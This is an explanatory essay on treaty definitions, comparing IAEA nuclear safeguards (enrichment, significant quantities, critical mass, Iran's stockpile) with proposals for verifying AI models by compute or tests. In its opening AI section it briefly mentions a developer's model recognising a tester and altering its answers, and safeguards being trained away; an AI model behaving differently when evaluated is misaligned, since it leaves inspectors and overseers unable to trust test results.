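# Defining what a treaty controls: fissile material, chemical agents and AI models

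## What a treaty definition must do

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, along with some of the materials and equipment for making them. Many of these treaties provide for inspection, so negotiators have to define what the treaty controls in terms that another country's officials can check. They did this for nuclear and chemical weapons decades ago. Some laws and several draft treaties have tried to do it for artificial intelligence (AI), but no definition is generally accepted yet.

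An inspector can measure how much of the uranium in a steel cylinder is uranium-235, the variety that matters most for bombs and reactors. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and under controlled conditions the number reaching her detector is proportional to the share of uranium-235 in the sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does this routinely. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a portable detector gives the enrichment of uranium powders and pellets within minutes. For cylinders, software reaches an accuracy of 1–2% through steel less than 10 mm thick, provided that the uranium is in balance with its decay products. The reading describes only the outer layer, because about 27.5 mm of uranium dioxide powder absorbs nearly all the rays from deeper down, so inspectors also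 weigh containers, count neutrons and send samples to laboratories. All of these checks examine the material itself, so the inspector does not have to ask who made the uranium or what they want it for.

The other inspector has a file of model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that make up a trained AI model. He can measure the file's size, work out the model's general design, and compare the file bit by bit with another copy. These checks will not show him whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and at best they will let him make a rough guess at how much computing the developer used to train it. The developer may not know the model's abilities either. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, many properties of the most advanced models are hard for even their developers to verify directly,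 because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough.

An inspector can run the model and question it, but this tests only its behaviour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and alter the answers. They add that checks on a public product leave its training history unknown. An inspector could find that a model gives dangerous help without learning whether someone trained its safeguards away or they never worked.

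Sealing the disk that holds a model's weights would not help an inspector much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone who gains access to the weights can copy and spread them without the physical constraints that apply to uranium. To monitor the model's use, an inspector would have to monitor every running copy, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a small number of data centres.

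### Atoms, chemicals and models

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but its isotopes have different numbers of neutrons. Isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions but very differently in nuclear ones. Uranium from a mine is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 and the industrial process that raises it.

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and anywhere from zero to ten neutrons. In a chain reaction, these neutrons split other nuclei. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split, and it grows if more than one does. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines an isotope as fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile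 but uranium-238 is not, so two lumps of uranium that look and weigh the same may have very different uses.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) joined as nuclear-weapon states. Their duties include negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

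The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects the chemical industry under the convention. Ordinary factories use many poisonous chemicals to make harmless products, which is less of a problem with uranium, so the negotiators combined lists of particular molecules, called schedules, with a general rule about purpose.

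An AI language model starts as a set of random numbers. During training, computers run huge amounts of text through it, compare its prediction of each next piece of text with what actually follows, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Post-training is further training after this first large run, for instance on worked examples, on human ratings of answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. It shapes how the model behaves and can also make it considerably more capable. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer used to produce it, and several laws now attach duties to models above a set amount.

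### Three jobs

A treaty definition determines what the parties may not make or may hold only under conditions. It also triggers duties, usually declaration and inspection, and settles disputes over whether someone has broken the rules.

A definition sets a boundary only if it leaves something out. The IAEA's Statute does this for "special fissionable material" with a short list: plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and any material containing one of these. Uranium straight from the mine is not on the list and comes under a separate heading with lighter treatment. By contrast, an American executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" already covers. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that a word that includes every AI system cannot mark the point at which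 more capable systems need closer checks. A president may not want such a line in an executive order, but a treaty that controls some models and leaves others alone would need one.

Triggers usually involve an amount. Safeguards agreements use a unit called the effective kilogram, which for uranium enriched to 1% or more is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Reactors and enrichment plants always count as nuclear facilities. Any other place becomes one when it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram, and the state must then give the IAEA its design details. Because the enrichment is squared, the threshold is much lower for more dangerous material. It is 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, which is typical of reactor fuel, and a little over 1.2 kg at 90%.

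For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trigger that would apply before training. A developer would notify its government or an international body that it planned to train a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would check that notice before granting access. Bello reports a call, led by Finland and Norway and backed by signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission, for an institution that could convene states later, when models cross capability thresholds. She objects that states cannot act together on a threshold if they have not defined it together and may not know when a model has crossed it.

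Wording matters most in settling a dispute, because the accused party has every reason to read it narrowly. The wording also has to be in the state's own agreement, because that is the text that binds it. The IAEA (2001) stated in an earlier edition of its glossary that the glossary has no legal status and is no basis for deciding problems of definition. If an agreement is not written down, there is no definition to apply. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can look up which decisions count as military or how much a human must do.

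A written line still fails as a treaty definition if two competent examiners can disagree about which side of it an object falls on. In an example from Bello, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" for self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. By contrast, if two laboratories weighed and scanned the same uranium cylinder, their results might differ by a per cent or two.

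### Four tests

A definition does these jobs better when it uses a property that an inspector can measure on the item, that people can know before harm is possible, that tracks the harm, and that keeps its meaning as knowledge grows.

An inspector who can measure the item itself does not have to rely on the owner's account. IAEA inspectors typically choose three to five hand-held instruments for a visit, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Equipment*, and use them to check the form, isotopic composition and quantity of the material. For AI, Baker and colleagues limit their verification schemes to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. This is a looser requirement than measuring the item itself, because data and code are records of how a developer made or used a model, and the inspector must first establish that the records are authentic.

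Timing is the easiest question to overlook. Inspectors have some time to catch a diversion of nuclear material because the state must still turn it into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days starting from plutonium metal or high enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more), and three to twelve months starting from low enriched uranium. Inspectors can plan their visits around those figures. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, which is why the notification scheme could work. But test results come only after a model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally, where outsiders can't see it.

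A treaty definition should track the harm, meaning that what it measures should be closely related to the danger. Rules often work through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm, as when police measure speed because the worry is crashes. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations of training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes another proxy, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). The company calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. It names no figure for a limit and concedes that applying shared standards will always take some judgement. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an inspector proves beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model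 scores below Y on a risk test, someone still has to show separately that X or Y is related to the danger.

Isotopes are a far better basis for a definition, because the chain reaction depends on them directly. Even so, the list in the IAEA Statute omits neptunium-237, which is fissile, and americium, which may be usable in a nuclear explosive. The IAEA monitors separated stocks of both under a special scheme. Its Board of Governors can add materials to the list, but under the standard safeguards agreement an addition binds a state only when that state accepts it.

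A treaty definition must keep its meaning as technology changes. In 1977 the IAEA Bulletin described a portable meter that inspectors used to measure enrichment from the same gamma ray they use now. Detectors have improved since then, but 20% uranium-235 is still the same material. Computing has no such fixed point. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They deliberately avoid tying the definition to today's leading chips, because one year's industrial computing power may be consumer-grade in a later year. Their wording will age well, but somebody has to decide every year which chips are high-end.

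### Four kinds of definition

Some rules define a thing by a property of the thing itself. A ban on carrying knives with blades longer than three inches is one example, and a police officer needs only a ruler to enforce it. Definitions by isotope or molecular structure work the same way. Such rules are easy to apply, but they ignore purpose, so the knife ban covers a cook on her way to work as well as a mugger.

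A definition by purpose excludes items kept for legitimate uses. A crowbar, for example, is a burglar's tool only if its owner means to break into a house. Such a definition also covers tools invented after the legislature passed the law. But no instrument can measure intention, so an inspector has to infer it from how much material there is, where the owner keeps it, and whether the paperwork makes sense.

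A definition can depend on a thing's history. An organic tomato may be indistinguishable from any other, so the certifier visits the farm and reads its records. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no later test can change a state's status. Training compute is also a fact about history, in this case how the developer made the model, and an inspector has to find it in the data centre and its logs. Martin and Kelly (2026) take this approach in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argue that states can constrain the process of developing and deploying advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

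The last kind is definition by performance. A medicine bottle counts as child-resistant if enough small children fail to open it. In the American test, examiners give a panel of children five minutes with the package, then show them how it opens and give them five minutes more. The demonstration matters because children who couldn't open the package on their own may be able to once they have seen how. A rule that controls AI models according to what they can do works similarly, and its results also depend on how hard the examiners try to bring out a model's abilities.

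Working definitions often mix these kinds. The IAEA's additional protocol, which widens what states must report, covers exports of the graphite that some reactors use to slow down neutrons. The graphite must be purer than five parts per million boron equivalent (a measure of how many neutrons the impurities absorb), denser than 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre, intended for use in a nuclear reactor, and exported to one country in amounts above 30 tonnes within twelve months. A laboratory can measure the purity and density, and customs records the tonnage, but an inspector has to find out whether the buyer intends to use the graphite in a reactor.

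## Critical mass and the IAEA's significant quantity

A few grams of plutonium-239 metal will not sustain a chain reaction, although the isotope is fissile, because most of the neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest mass of a fissile material that sustains one in a given shape, density and surroundings. The IAEA plans its inspections around a different figure, the significant quantity (SQ), which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium (HEU). Physics determines the critical mass for a given arrangement, but advisers to the IAEA proposed the significant quantities in 1977, and specialists still disagree about whether they chose well.

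### What fixes a critical mass

A neutron travelling through uranium can bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed without splitting it, or split it. Physicists express the chance of each outcome as a cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to the neutron, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres). Cross-sections depend on the isotope and the neutron's speed. Uranium-235 counts as fissile because its fission cross-section for slow neutrons is large.

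Let ν be the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, about 2.5 for uranium-235, and let q be the probability that any one of them causes another fission. Each fission then causes k = νq new ones on average. A lump of metal is critical when k reaches 1, because the reaction then sustains itself. For uranium-235 this happens when q is 0.4, so the reaction continues even if six in every ten neutrons cause no further fission.

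Many of the wasted neutrons leak out through the surface. Volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface only with the square, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, and therefore the smallest critical mass. If someone rolled a barely critical sphere into a thin sheet, the reaction would stop. A reflector, which is a surrounding layer of material that scatters escaping neutrons back inwards, also lowers the critical mass.

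Critical mass depends on density. In denser metal the nuclei are closer together, so a neutron travels a shorter distance between collisions. The critical radius r shrinks in proportion to that distance, so r varies as 1/ρ, where ρ is the density. The mass of the sphere varies as ρr³, and so as 1/ρ². Metal that is 1% denser needs about 2% less mass. Plutonium metal has several crystal forms with quite different densities, so a critical mass for plutonium means little unless the density is stated.

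To compare isotopes, physicists quote the critical mass of a bare sphere, with no reflector, at normal density.

| Isotope | Bare-sphere critical mass |
|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 10 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 15 kg |
| Plutonium-240 | 40 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 52 kg |
| Americium-241 | 55–77 kg |
| Neptunium-237 | 60 kg |

These figures are for pure isotopes. Mixing in uranium-238 raises the critical mass steeply, because it dilutes the uranium-235 and absorbs neutrons, usually without fissioning. The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 185 kg for uranium at 45% enrichment and more than 780 kg at just under 20%.

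Published estimates of americium-241's critical mass differ by about a third. A better experiment might narrow that range, but it would not change the critical mass itself. Every uranium-235 nucleus has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, and these fix its cross-sections. Engineers may find an arrangement that needs less material, but the critical mass of a sphere of the same metal, at the same density and temperature, is the same now as it was in 1945.

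Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years, so plutonium stored for decades no longer has the isotopic mix on its original label. The IAEA allows for this decay in its accounts, and an inspector can measure the stock again as accurately as before.

### The significant quantity

Under the standard Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement, inspectors aim for the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agreement does not specify how much material is significant or how many days count as timely. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, was given the job of finding these numbers. After several years' work, the panel submitted its estimates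 in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

Nearly fifty years later the IAEA still uses the same values. In its 2022 glossary it defines the significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
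| Plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238 | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

For plutonium, inspectors count the total mass of the element, whatever its mix of isotopes. For uranium they count only the uranium-235, so one SQ of HEU is about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%. The IAEA calls plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU direct-use material because a state could make a weapon from them without first enriching them or converting them into another element in a reactor. Low enriched uranium (LEU), natural uranium and thorium would need one of those steps, and their SQs are larger.

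The figures for direct-use material are older than SAGSI's advice. In an account of its safeguards from the early 1980s, the IAEA traced them to a United Nations report of October 1967. The report estimated the "threshold amount" for a single explosive device as 8 kg of plutonium with more than 95% plutonium-239, 25 kg of uranium with more than 90–95% uranium-235, or 8 kg of uranium-233. The SQs kept these weights but applied them to a much wider range of material. The estimate for nearly pure uranium-235, for example, became an SQ of 25 kg of uranium-235 in any uranium enriched to 20% or more. The IAEA acknowledged that the SQs matched the 1967 estimates in weight "though not exactly in composition".

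Every edition of the IAEA's glossary that defines the SQ warns against confusing it with a critical mass. An SQ is the amount of material a state would have to divert at the start, including unavoidable losses in conversion and shaping, while a critical mass is the amount actually present in one arrangement. The IAEA's early account adds that the critical mass is smaller than the threshold amount. The table of bare spheres lists 52 kg for uranium-235, more than the SQ of 25 kg, but a bare sphere at normal density is only a standard for comparison. Other densities and surroundings can give lower values, so the bare-sphere figure is not an amount that is safe to leave unguarded.

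The IAEA uses the SQ to set how large a loss its inspections should be able to detect. The SQ is not a legal limit and plays no part in defining what the treaty controls. A state's agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, so a state that holds 7 kg of plutonium in a civil programme has to declare it just as it would declare 9 kg. The state can ask for exemptions, for example for gram quantities inside measuring instruments.

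The SQ also applies only to what governments might do. A national regulator guarding against theft may treat a far smaller amount as significant, partly because plutonium is so toxic. The IAEA observed in the same account that one missing SQ could have considerable political repercussions in some states without nuclear weapons, but hardly any meaning in a state that already has an arsenal.

### From kilograms to inspection dates

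SAGSI based its idea of "timely" on the conversion time, the IAEA's term for the time a state needs to turn diverted material into weapon parts. The estimates are based on the pessimistic assumptions that the necessary plants already exist, that the state has tried out its processes on substitute materials, and that it has made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

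The IAEA then sets a detection time of about the same length. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) lists the resulting goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
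| LEU, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

States for which the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity could have longer goals.

Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, found the first row puzzling. He thought 7–10 days a reasonable estimate of the conversion time, citing the pace at which American laboratories had worked in 1945, but objected that a goal of one month would let a state finish before the next inspection. The one-month figure may come from the IAEA's early account, which took "the same order of magnitude" to mean a factor of one to three, since three times ten days is a month. That would explain the number but not answer Cochran's objection. He also argued that even a goal that matched the conversion time would leave too little time for the IAEA's staff to write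 a report, for its board to send the matter to the UN Security Council, and for governments to put pressure on the state.

The IAEA's timing figures have changed over the years, although its SQs and the physical properties of the materials have not. Its goal for plutonium and HEU was two to three weeks in the early 1980s and a month by 2001. The estimated time for turning LEU into weapon components was at first about a year and later three to twelve months.

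Frequent inventories are difficult partly because they interrupt production. For a full inventory of a plant that handles powders and liquids, the operator must stop work, clean out the equipment and, ideally, put all the material into a form that instruments can measure accurately. The IAEA estimated in its early account that this often takes longer than seven to ten days, so a plant that had to complete an inventory that often would produce nothing. Four shutdowns a year was the practical maximum, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between full inventories, inspectors used seals, cameras, partial inventories and, at some larger plants, a continuous presence.

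The quantity component of the IAEA's inspection goal is that inspectors should do enough at a plant to conclude that nobody has diverted 1 significant quantity (SQ) or more during an accounting period. The IAEA now writes a separate plan for each state, but it still uses the SQ to set targets, such as the probability of detecting the loss of 1 SQ within a given time.

### Counting Iran's uranium

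Iran's stockpile shows how the unit works and where its limits are. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, a November 2025 Castanet news report, gives the IAEA's last figure as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 kg gives 10.6 SQs. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press that the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, which is the same result rounded down. He added that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon.

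A kilogram of uranium-235 counts the same toward a significant quantity (SQ) at 20%, 60% and 90% enrichment. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, gave critical masses for uranium inside identical reflectors of about 400 kg at 20% enrichment and 28 kg at 90%. These amounts are 3.2 and 1.0 SQs, although each is one critical mass. The effective kilogram, which uses the square of the enrichment, gives 16 and 22.7, so it tracks critical mass much more closely. The blog credited Matt Bunn with pointing out that this older unit is a rough guide to a bomb's worth of material. On this measure Iran's stock is 158.7 effective kilograms, or a little over six times 25.

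The better answer depends on whether the state can enrich the material further. The effective kilogram better describes the position of a state with no enrichment plant, which can only use the material as it is. A state that can enrich further can concentrate most of the uranium-235, so the total of 264.5 kg is the relevant quantity. For an inspectorate that has to plan for the worse case, ten is the safer number.

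The IAEA cannot currently check either. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a restricted IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the HEU more than a year earlier. Inspectors could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kg, and the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium were also unknown. Converting the larger figure into SQs requires knowing how enriched the uranium is. At 5% it would contain 430 kg of uranium-235, or 5.7 SQs, and at 2% it would contain 2.3 SQs.

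The IAEA calculated the 440.9 kg figure before Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had access to no other facility. The standard detection goal for HEU outside spent fuel was one month, and seventeen months had passed. Grossi's report therefore stated that the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion. The standard safeguards agreement provides for a finding in almost those words when inspectors can neither prove a violation nor rule one out. In the early 1980s, the IAEA recorded that its director general had needed to report such a finding only twice.

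### Does physics fix the number?

In an early account, the IAEA said that its figures for quantity, time and probability "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy has to play a part in choosing them. Physics alone cannot determine the quantity because a more experienced programme needs less material to make a weapon. In a footnote, the IAEA conceded that the highly sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce both the critical mass and the threshold amount, but it called these special cases that it did not need to consider.

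Critics have disputed that footnote's conclusion. Cochran reports that the NRDC had earlier called the SQs for direct-use material technically indefensible and proposed cutting them about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and roughly 3 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. The NRDC relied on its own estimates of how the amount of material needed for a weapon falls as technical capability rises. If the NRDC is right, a state could divert enough plutonium for several weapons while staying below the 8 kg that inspectors aim to detect.

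Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives some independent support for a smaller correction. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore attributes the difference to the two bodies' assumptions about the adversary. The American figure is therefore hard to use as proof that the IAEA's is wrong, since a department guarding its own stocks may well plan for a more capable opponent than an agency checking a country with no weapons programme. It does show that a government with extensive weapons experience thinks less than 8 kg could matter.

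Moore's main complaint is that people misread the significant quantity (SQ). Some call it the minimum amount needed for a device. Others call it the approximate amount for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb, as the physicist Edwin Lyman did in an article that Moore otherwise praises. The IAEA's wording is looser than either description, since an amount at which a weapon "cannot be excluded" might be more than a skilled maker needs and less than a clumsy one would use up. Moore reprints the IAEA's table, but his version has uranium-233 where the original has uranium-235, in the rows for both high and low enriched uranium, so the figures are best taken from the IAEA's own table.

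Moore describes practical and political obstacles to lowering the SQs. He estimates that cutting the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and he calls the IAEA chronically underfunded. He also regards any change to the SQs as politically charged among its member states.

A simplified example shows where the extra work comes from. Suppose a store holds 400 identical cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can if the state has removed an SQ. If they open n cans at random, the probability of missing any one emptied can is about 1 − n/400, and the probability of missing all r emptied cans is about (1 − n/400)ʳ. With an SQ of 8 kg, r is 8 and they need to open 100 cans. They need to open 175 with an SQ of 4 kg and 360 with the NRDC's 1 kg.

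So halving the SQ raises the work in this store by three-quarters, close to Moore's estimate. More frequent inspections, the reason he gives, explain only part of the increase. In the IAEA's scheme, the conversion time mostly determines how often inspectors visit, and the SQ determines how much they check. A lower SQ might therefore mean larger samples as much as extra visits.

Some plants would run into a harder limit, because measurements are never exact. Cochran puts the accounting discrepancy at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, at 0.5–1% of the plutonium processed. A pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, would process some 800 kg of plutonium and have a discrepancy of 4–8 kg, or half to one SQ at the present value of 8 kg. If the SQ were 1 kg, the discrepancy would be four to eight SQs, and extra bookkeeping with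 the same instruments would not find the loss of one. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so at the same percentage their discrepancies would be too.

The IAEA had already met this problem with LEU. At a few fuel plants in the early 1980s, it set an inspection goal of up to five SQs because it considered it unreasonable to demand what was technically impossible. It argued that diverted LEU would still have to go through a reactor or an enrichment plant, where inspectors would have another chance to detect it. That argument doesn't apply to separated plutonium, which needs neither. At research reactors, by contrast, inspectors counted fuel assemblies and aimed to notice a single missing one, which usually contained no more than 400 grams of HEU. The smallest loss that inspectors aimed to detect therefore ranged from a small fraction of an SQ to several, depending on whether they could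 count the material or had to measure it.

Moore also cites a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that some materials may be under-regulated while others face disproportionately tight accounting. If so, the IAEA might offset the cost of stricter treatment of the dangerous materials by relaxing its treatment of others, instead of finding the money for a lower SQ across the board. Cutting every figure by the same factor, as the NRDC proposed for direct-use material, would not correct the imbalances among those materials.

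The arguments for keeping 8 kg are therefore mostly about budgets, instruments and what states will tolerate. These are reasonable grounds for a planning figure, as long as nobody presents 8 kg as the amount below which a weapon is impossible. Moore argues that there is an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without the IAEA detecting it at the present SQs. He writes that the hole needs to be recognized, continually evaluated and, if leaving the SQs unchanged is too risky, adjusted.

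The risk could grow as skill spreads. The IAEA excluded the nuclear-weapon states' techniques when it set its figure, but it also expected nuclear technology to keep spreading and the number of capable states to rise. A figure chosen for beginners becomes less suitable as there are fewer beginners. Training-compute thresholds similarly become less suitable as algorithmic efficiency improves and developers need less computing to reach the same performance. Nuclear cross-sections, however, are fixed, and all weapon makers have to work with them, whatever their skill. The NRDC's criticism was that 8 kg had been too high from the start.

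## The 20% line between low and high enriched uranium

At 20% enrichment, the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium drops from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg. The agency also reclassifies the uranium from indirect-use material, which a state could not use in a weapon as it is, to direct-use material.

A store of 400 kg of uranium enriched to 19.9% contains 79.6 kg of uranium-235, or 1.06 SQs. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors would aim to detect its loss within a year. At 20%, the store would contain 400 grams more uranium-235, but it would count as 3.2 SQs, and inspectors would aim to detect its loss within a month.

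The countries that export nuclear technology also used the 20% line in an early version of their guidelines, printed in the IAEA Bulletin. Under these guidelines, a country that bought an enrichment plant had to agree not to use it to enrich uranium above 20% without the seller's consent.

### A smooth curve

These rules change abruptly at 20%, but the critical mass of uranium does not.

| Enrichment | Bare-sphere critical mass | Uranium-235 in it |
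|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 kg | 52 kg |
| 45% | 185 kg | 83 kg |
| Just under 20% | more than 780 kg | about 155 kg |

A smooth curve through the last two values suggests that, near the 20% line, each percentage point of enrichment lost adds roughly 9% to the critical mass. Going from 21% to 20% therefore makes almost the same difference as going from 20% to 19%.

The curve does have a natural end, but at a much lower enrichment. Below about 6%, according to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *Science*, uranium-238 absorbs so many neutrons that a lump of plain metal cannot sustain a reaction, however large it is. Ordinary power reactors can run on 3–5% fuel because water in the core slows the neutrons, and uranium-235 captures slow neutrons far more readily. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons grows too slowly for a nuclear explosion. Treaty drafters who wanted a line with a physical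 basis could therefore draw one near 6%, though just above it the critical mass is so large that the material has no practical military use.

### Measuring enrichment

No other property of uranium marks the 20% line, so inspectors have to measure a batch's enrichment. An inspector first uses a hand-held gamma-ray detector to measure a standard of known enrichment. She then measures the sample from the same distance and corrects for the thickness of the container wall, which she can measure with an ultrasonic gauge.

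Radioactive decay is random, so a count of N rays has an uncertainty of about √N. Ten thousand counts give an uncertainty of 1%, and halving it takes four times as long. Errors in the wall correction add to this. If a reading is accurate to 1–2%, the uncertainty at 20% enrichment is 0.2–0.4 percentage points. Makers of research reactor fuel commonly aim for 19.75%, so a hand-held detector could easily show 20% for such fuel even though nobody has broken a rule.

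Some software measures enrichment without a calibration standard by comparing gamma rays from uranium-235 with those from the decay products of uranium-238. Its results are wrong for freshly processed uranium, because processing separates the uranium from those products. The products build back up at a rate set by thorium-234's half-life of 24 days, reaching 97% of their normal level after about four months.

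When a reading near the line matters, inspectors send a sample of a few grams to a laboratory. A mass spectrometer turns the uranium into charged atoms, sorts them by weight and counts each isotope. The uncertainty is typically around a tenth of a per cent of the value, or 0.02 percentage points at 20%, so the test can easily tell 19.75% from 20%, but the result takes weeks.

Inspectors at enrichment plants also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because the process scatters microscopic particles that keep the enrichment of the gas they came from. In early 2023 the IAEA reported particles enriched to as much as 83.7% at Fordow, a plant where Iran had declared enrichment of up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. Such particles can show that a plant reached a certain enrichment, but not how much material it made.

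### Where 20% came from

Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20% limit to an American export decision in 1954. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower had proposed that the nuclear powers share material and technology for peaceful use. A policy directive of August 1954 then recommended helping other countries build research reactors, as long as the fuel was "of less than weapons grade", a phrase officials had not yet defined.

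Lawrence Hafstad directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Using information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, he judged uranium enriched up to 10% to be safe in any quantity. He judged uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% to be safe only if no country held more than a certain total, which he set lower for higher enrichments.

He could have set the limit at 10%, but American reactors used fuel enriched to about 93%, and exported reactors would perform worse with less enriched fuel. At 20%, a reactor would need only 20–25% more uranium-235 than the American version, which he thought "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Reactor cost and performance therefore helped determine the enrichment limit, and the quantity limit was meant to contain the extra risk.

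The limit on quantity did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, and he thought most of the fuel could be enriched to 10% or less. He recommended a first allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235, which he believed would supply "three to perhaps fifty" reactors. But American companies sold larger designs, and refuelling just one of these could exhaust a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. By 1978 it had exported almost 18 tons of HEU for research reactors, nearly 2.7 tons of it in 1967.

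Worries about proliferation brought the 20% limit back. In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert research reactors to LEU, and in 1980 an international study led by the IAEA called 20% or less "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability". Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered restoring the limit on quantity, which had made 20% acceptable to Hafstad.

The United States separately adopted the same 20% threshold in its domestic rules. Kemp and colleagues report that the AEC organised a new study in the mid-1960s and then exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20% from its security rules for domestic users. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the civilian industry, adopted the same threshold in 1979. Kemp and colleagues cannot say why the two agencies appear to have disregarded the Los Alamos findings, because the details are still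 secret. They suggest that research reactors used too little of this fuel to cause concern, and that the AEC's advisers expected the industry to run on plutonium, which would make 15% enriched uranium a minor concern by comparison. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons.

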